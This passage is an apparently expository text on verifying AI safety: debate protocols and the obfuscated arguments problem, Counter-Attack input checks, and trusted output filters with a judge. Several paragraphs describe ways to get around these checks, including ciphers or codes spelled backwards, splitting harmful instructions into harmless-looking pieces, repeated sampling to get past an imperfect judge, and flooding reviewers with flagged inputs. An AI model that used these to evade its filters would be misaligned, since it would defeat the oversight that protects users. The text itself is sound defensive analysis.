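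The main objection is that the critic may be unable to find the error. In the seed example, the critic has to know which half has the wrong count, which may require counting 2^199 seeds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with pointing out this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. A dishonest debater can easily produce an argument with one false step that neither side can locate. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues had based their hopes for real debates on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may be false for obfuscated arguments.

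Later protocols limit what the debaters have to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduces a protocol in which the honest side can win with a bounded running time, but it covers a limited class of problems. The main refinement since then is *prover-estimator* debate, introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The critic estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The proposer cannot exploit errors in these estimates if it also cannot tell the false step from the others. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and only for arguments that do not depend too heavily on any one step.

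Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems with a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for each question. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, so a critic who checks one of them at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the proposer says only 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses.

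Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If each disputed step needs its own supporting argument, down to d levels, the critic exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, a few thousand repeated debates would almost certainly expose the lie, while verifying every step would take nearly ten billion checks.

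This refinement does little for safety certificates. The claim that none of 4,096 prompts leaks is false if even one does, so ρ is 4,096 and debate is no better than trying every prompt. The claim that fewer than 5% of them leak is less sensitive. If it is false, at least 205 prompts leak, and a random pick finds one at least 5% of the time, but a tester could pick prompts at random without a debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than ρ^d questions if it uses human judgement as a black box. Sum-check avoids this barrier by evaluating the formula at points that are not bits, but a human judge cannot answer questions at such points.

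A debate about whether a finished model has an exploit is also very short. The critic wins at once if it can name an exploit. Otherwise, the judge learns only that another red team failed to find one.

### Testing each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which checks each input while the classifier is in use. It runs an attack that looks for another input within distance ε that the classifier answers differently. If the attack finds one, Counter-Attack flags the original input, and the operator can reject it or send it to a slower and more reliable reviewer. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

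Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, the classifier labels everything up to 10 harmless and everything from 11 up harmful, and ε is 2. An attacker who may change 11 by up to 2 can reach 9, which the classifier labels harmless. But Counter-Attack flags 9, because 11 is within distance 2 of it and has a different label. The same reasoning works for any classifier. If a change of at most ε turns x into an x′ with a different label, then x is also within ε of x′, so an exact attack on x′ will find x or another input within ε that has a different label from x′.

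An attacker who may change the input by more than ε can still succeed. In the example, changing 11 to 8 gets past the check. In general, this attacker needs an x′ with a wrong answer such that every input within ε of x′ has that same answer. This is an ∃∀ question, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The defence must solve an ordinary attack problem for each input, which is NP-hard. The asymmetry is reversed when training a robust classifier, where the developer faces the ∃∀ question and the attacker faces only an ∃ question.

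To get this advantage, the operator has to do more computation for every input. Marro and Lombardi's experiments with exact and heuristic attacks took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one for each pairing of image and network, although the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters. Even then, the exact solver failed to establish the smallest successful change for 12% of the images in one dataset and 16% in the other.

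A heuristic attack is much faster, but it may miss a neighbour with a different answer and let an unsafe input through. A defence that uses a lower bound on the distance never lets such an input through, but it may flag safe ones. A defence that always runs in polynomial time cannot produce the same reversal, because an attacker can guess an input and run the whole defended system on it, so the attack problem stays in NP.

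Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker's permitted change is much larger than ε. This is the normal case for chat models, because an attacker can rewrite the entire prompt. A flagged input also counts as a failed attack under the guarantee, so the guarantee offers no protection against an attacker who tries to overwhelm the reviewers with flagged inputs.

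### Replacing harmful outputs

The trusted output filter that Feng and Stiller describe waits until the model M has written its reply. For a prompt p, the filtered system returns

F(p) = s₀ if J(M(p)) = 1, and F(p) = M(p) otherwise.

Here s₀ is a fixed text that the judge J accepts, such as a refusal, so J(F(p)) = 0 for every p. This proof covers all 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens without analysing the model's weights, although M itself may still be as hard to certify as any network in the reductions. The proof also holds for a model that samples its replies, provided J always gives the same verdict on the same text, because the filter judges the reply the model produced.

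The guarantee holds only if nobody can bypass the filter. Anyone who downloads the weights can run M without it. The operator also has to run the judge J on every reply and hold back the text until J returns a verdict. If the system displays words as the model produces them, a user may read half the instructions for a weapon before the filter blocks the rest. In a conversation, J has to check the whole exchange, because an attacker could collect the instructions in ten harmless-looking pieces.

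### When the judge is wrong

Let H be the standard that the developer really cares about, with H(y) = 1 if the output y is harmful. The question for the filtered system is then whether

∃p [J(M(p)) = 0 and H(M(p)) = 1],

that is, whether some prompt leads to a harmful reply that the judge misses. This has the same form as the original search for an exploit, and ruling it out is again a claim about every prompt. If H were an efficient program, the developer could use it as the judge and the difficulty would disappear. For harms such as fake news, the developer has only approximations to H.

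These approximations can differ most on the replies that matter, as Wan and colleagues found when they compared eight evaluators. An attacker can also look for replies that an approximation gets wrong. Feng and Stiller's judge for leaked codes recognises only plain text and one common encoding, so it would miss a code spelled backwards. Their formal model excludes leaks that no efficient decoder can recognise.

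If a judge randomly misses one in 1,000 harmful replies, an attacker who can make the model write 3,000 different ones will probably get at least one past the judge. An attacker who can work out what kind of text the judge misses may need far fewer attempts.

The majority vote that Lu describes helps only with random mistakes. A judge that cannot read a particular cipher will miss harm written in it however often the judge runs. An interactive proof would not expose this error either, because the judge J is part of the circuit whose safety is being proved. Debate could help if a critic can find the harm that the judge overlooked and point it out.

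Filters give their strongest guarantees when harm can be tested exactly. For example, the payment tool with a $100 limit blocks payments by comparing two numbers.
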